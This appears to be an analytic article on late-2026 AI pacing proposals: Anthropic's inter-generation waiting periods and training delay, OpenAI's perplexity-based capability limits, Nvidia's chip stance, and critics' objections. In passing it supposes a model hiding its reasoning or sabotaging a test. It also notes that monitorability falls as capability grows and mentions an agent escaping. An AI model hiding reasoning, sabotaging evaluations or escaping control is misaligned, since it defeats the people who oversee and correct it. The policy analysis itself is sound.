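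Finally, officials could block the training or use of a model that passed a set level of capability without a matching improvement in its safety and security. A qualified agency would choose the levels, which the essay does not specify. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, while Lifland would rather cap the compute that labs spend on AI research. A cap would be easier to check, but it would hold back careful and careless labs equally, whereas Amodei's rule would give every lab a reason to work on safety.

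Amodei's proposal also addresses two of Huang's September objections. Huang had told the labs not to seek relief from existing laws while asking for new ones. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every new safety rule. He also disagrees with people who think liability is enough. Under his proposal, federal rules would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas.

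Amodei wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants Congress to pass the three chip bills.

### How a wait would lengthen development

Suppose a lab needs 180 days to develop its next model with the help of its newest one. If it did no work on capabilities during the wait, each generation would take 180 days plus the wait.

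| Wait | Time per generation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | None |
| 14 days | 194 days | 8% |
| 60 days | 240 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 270 days | 50% |

In practice the lab would keep using its previous model. If research went 80% as fast with that model, the lab would do 48 days' worth of work during a 60-day wait. It would have 132 days' worth left and would finish after 192 days, a delay of only 12 days.

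The delay grows when a new model is a big improvement. Suppose AI does most of the research, the newest model could produce its successor in 45 days, and the previous model works only a fifth as fast. During a 60-day wait, the previous model would do 12 days' worth of the newest model's work. The remaining 33 days' worth would follow the wait, so the successor would arrive after 93 days instead of 45. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits this case because the wait would hardly slow a lab whose models improve in small steps, but would more than halve the speed of one whose models were improving explosively.

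*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect of waiting periods over several generations of AI, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly behind the one being held back.

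Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. They come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, as do Gould and Bostock's results, so they do not independently confirm those results.

In September Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. At the same ratio of delay to wait, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer than that, because the ratio was lower for the longer of the two waits that Gould and Bostock tested. Amodei's plan would allow an agency to set a wait of about 174 days, but that is two to three times the length he suggests starting with.

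The effect would be even smaller if labs found ways around the rule. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, but Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A lab could produce ten models, each 5% better than the last, and end up with one that was 63% better without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

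The safety exemption may be harder to police. A tool that helps researchers find faults in a training run can make the model both safer and more capable. Someone would have to decide which purpose counts, and under Anthropic's version of the rule, Anthropic would make that decision.

Besides causing delay, the wait would give people time to study a model before it helped to build the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) mentions this benefit, but the forecasts do not measure it. If researchers found that a new model had hidden its reasoning or sabotaged a test, they could keep it away from its successor's training code. However, two weeks is too short to see how a model behaves on a task that lasts a month.

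### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company needs the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research has continued.

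The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, Diario TI reports. These changes probably matter more than the delay, because no system of pacing would cover a stolen model.

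Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had disclosed the delay before Amodei's essay, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something. The filing is fairly good evidence of a delay, but it doesn't confirm the dates. Embedded evaluators could confirm them if they were allowed to publish their findings.

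The prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors because safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose by about 7% on the morning the essay appeared. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it has since held back the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

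Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the same delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a lab that starts training six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, but its researchers keep working in the meantime and its rivals do not slow down.

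Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would delay the lab by only 84 days, even if it did nothing useful during them. Amodei describes the wait as a "first small step", and Lifland, who also wants much more, sees some value in practising. Labs that have tried a short wait will at least know how to separate a new model from their other research before a law requires it.

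### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman therefore want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Most other proposals for slowing AI assume that the danger would pass if researchers solved alignment.

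Suppose a government has an AI adviser whose plans always work, but no official can understand them. The officials can still reject a plan, but they have no basis for doing so, and after a few years they might approve everything. The results would stay good if the AI were aligned, but the officials would no longer be governing. Some people might accept this in return for cures and wealth. Altman and Brockman think society should decide, though they do not suggest how it should do so.

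Their other principle is that labs should show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The requirement for the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can see what a model is doing and why. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed for this purpose on 22 November. Altman supported him, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, average these logarithms over the text and reverse the sign. The result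 is the loss, *L*, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. Pachocki thinks new capabilities could appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50%. He does not know what they would be, and he is not proposing that range as the limit.

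If the text is new and private, a model cannot easily score well on perplexity by memorising answers, which is a clear advantage over an ordinary test. But the result depends heavily on the text. The same model will predict repetitive code better than poetry. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so nobody outside can repeat the measurement or fairly compare another lab's model. An independent evaluator could solve this by testing every lab's models on the same secret text.

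A more serious problem is that models also improve after pretraining, when labs teach them to reason and carry out tasks. A lab that had reached the limit could make its model much more capable this way without changing the perplexity measured earlier, so Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements. The proposed limit is also defined relative to people, while perplexity ranks models against each other and is of little use for comparing them with people.

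In September Amodei attributed the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. If he is right, a waiting period would have slowed OpenAI only a little this year. But he expects AI to help find better pretraining methods as early as 2027, so a waiting period could soon matter more.

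The two plans differ mainly in who would enforce them. Amodei wants a law. OpenAI wants shared standards and gives governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The company does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. This is surprising because OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September.

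OpenAI's experience shows why voluntary limits are fragile. Altman and Brockman write that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. By publishing its perplexity figures, OpenAI gives competitors some of this information about itself, but it needs the same from them. A joint promise not to build better models could also break antitrust law.

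According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position" for him and that the details would matter a lot. Amodei has praised OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common standard. The two plans could work together if a law adopted a measure that the labs had already tested.

### Huang's statement and speech

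Huang had resigned in November amid the spying allegation against a woman close to him. The allegation remains unproven, but it gave lawmakers reason to ask whether they could rely on Nvidia to keep its chips out of China. NDTV Profit reported that Musk and Altman welcomed his return. Both support pacing, but their companies still need Nvidia's chips.

In his written statement of 1 December and a speech in Washington, Huang discussed American AI infrastructure abroad, priority access to chips, open models, limits set by national security, and safeguards for AI agents. Interviewers in September had mostly asked him how labs should behave, but in December he mostly discussed who should get chips and models, which is what the bills before Congress would regulate.

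Huang had already supported open models and safeguards for agents. Nvidia had signed the open-models letter in July, and he had told Ezra Klein that labs must contain their agents. Accepting limits for national security is also consistent with his September view that governments should apply existing laws, since export controls are existing law. Such limits affect where Nvidia can sell chips but not how fast an American lab trains its models, so he and Amodei still disagreed substantially about pacing.

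The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia helped to defeat in 2025, was meant to give American customers priority access. A company that gives priority voluntarily can change its mind when a foreign buyer offers more.

Nvidia had changed its conduct more than its arguments, and now required some foreign cloud customers to install location-tracking software. The software covered about 100,000 chips, only about 0.5% of the AI chips that Epoch AI has counted, but its use made it harder to argue that tracking is impractical.

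Nvidia also has a new export-control committee. An internal committee can stop a suspicious sale before the chips leave, which is much easier than recovering them afterwards. But Nvidia profits from the sales its committee reviews, and outsiders cannot judge the committee unless Nvidia publishes how many sales it reviews and refuses. These steps did not persuade Congress to leave the matter to Nvidia. The three chip bills cleared their last obstacle to joining the defence package two days after Huang's statement.

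### Objections from investors, lawmakers and China

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that safety rules have fixed compliance costs and therefore favour large labs. If an assessment and the required tests cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million.

Amodei's answer is to regulate only frontier companies, so most small developers would pay nothing. That does not help a small company trying to reach the frontier, the kind most likely to threaten Anthropic. The government could reduce the problem by paying for the tests and charging each company according to its revenue. Unlike a fixed cost, the waiting period mainly burdens whichever lab has just made the biggest advance, and gives its competitors time to catch up.

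Freedom Bunker reports a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that the large labs would write the rules and that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei's demand for a defined process answers part of this. Courts could also review each order, and a law could require officials to publish their reasons. But the essay's safeguards against favouritism and political pressure are weak compared with the power its proposal would create.

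Other critics want much stricter limits. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would avoid arguments about whether 60 or 90 days is enough, but officials would still need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply before anyone had built it, and they would face the same measurement problems as with OpenAI's proposed limits.

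Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have the country resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On Lifland's assumptions, no American law could gain enough time on its own.

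Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown but supported incident reporting. Their position is understandable, because an equal slowdown might keep China in second place for longer, while both countries benefit from learning that an agent has escaped. Reporting would also fit the incident channel that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up, and it would not require either government to change how fast its labs worked.

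The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a global pact on AI. Demis Hassabis, whose lab Google DeepMind is based in London, endorsed the proposal. Britain can bring governments together, as it did at Bletchley Park in 2023, but most of the chips and the leading labs are in the United States and China. The pact would achieve little unless both countries took part, so Chinese opposition is a serious obstacle.

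Hassabis's support also contrasts with his company's recent pace. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The prisoner's dilemma predicts that a lab can sincerely want an agreement and still race until one exists.
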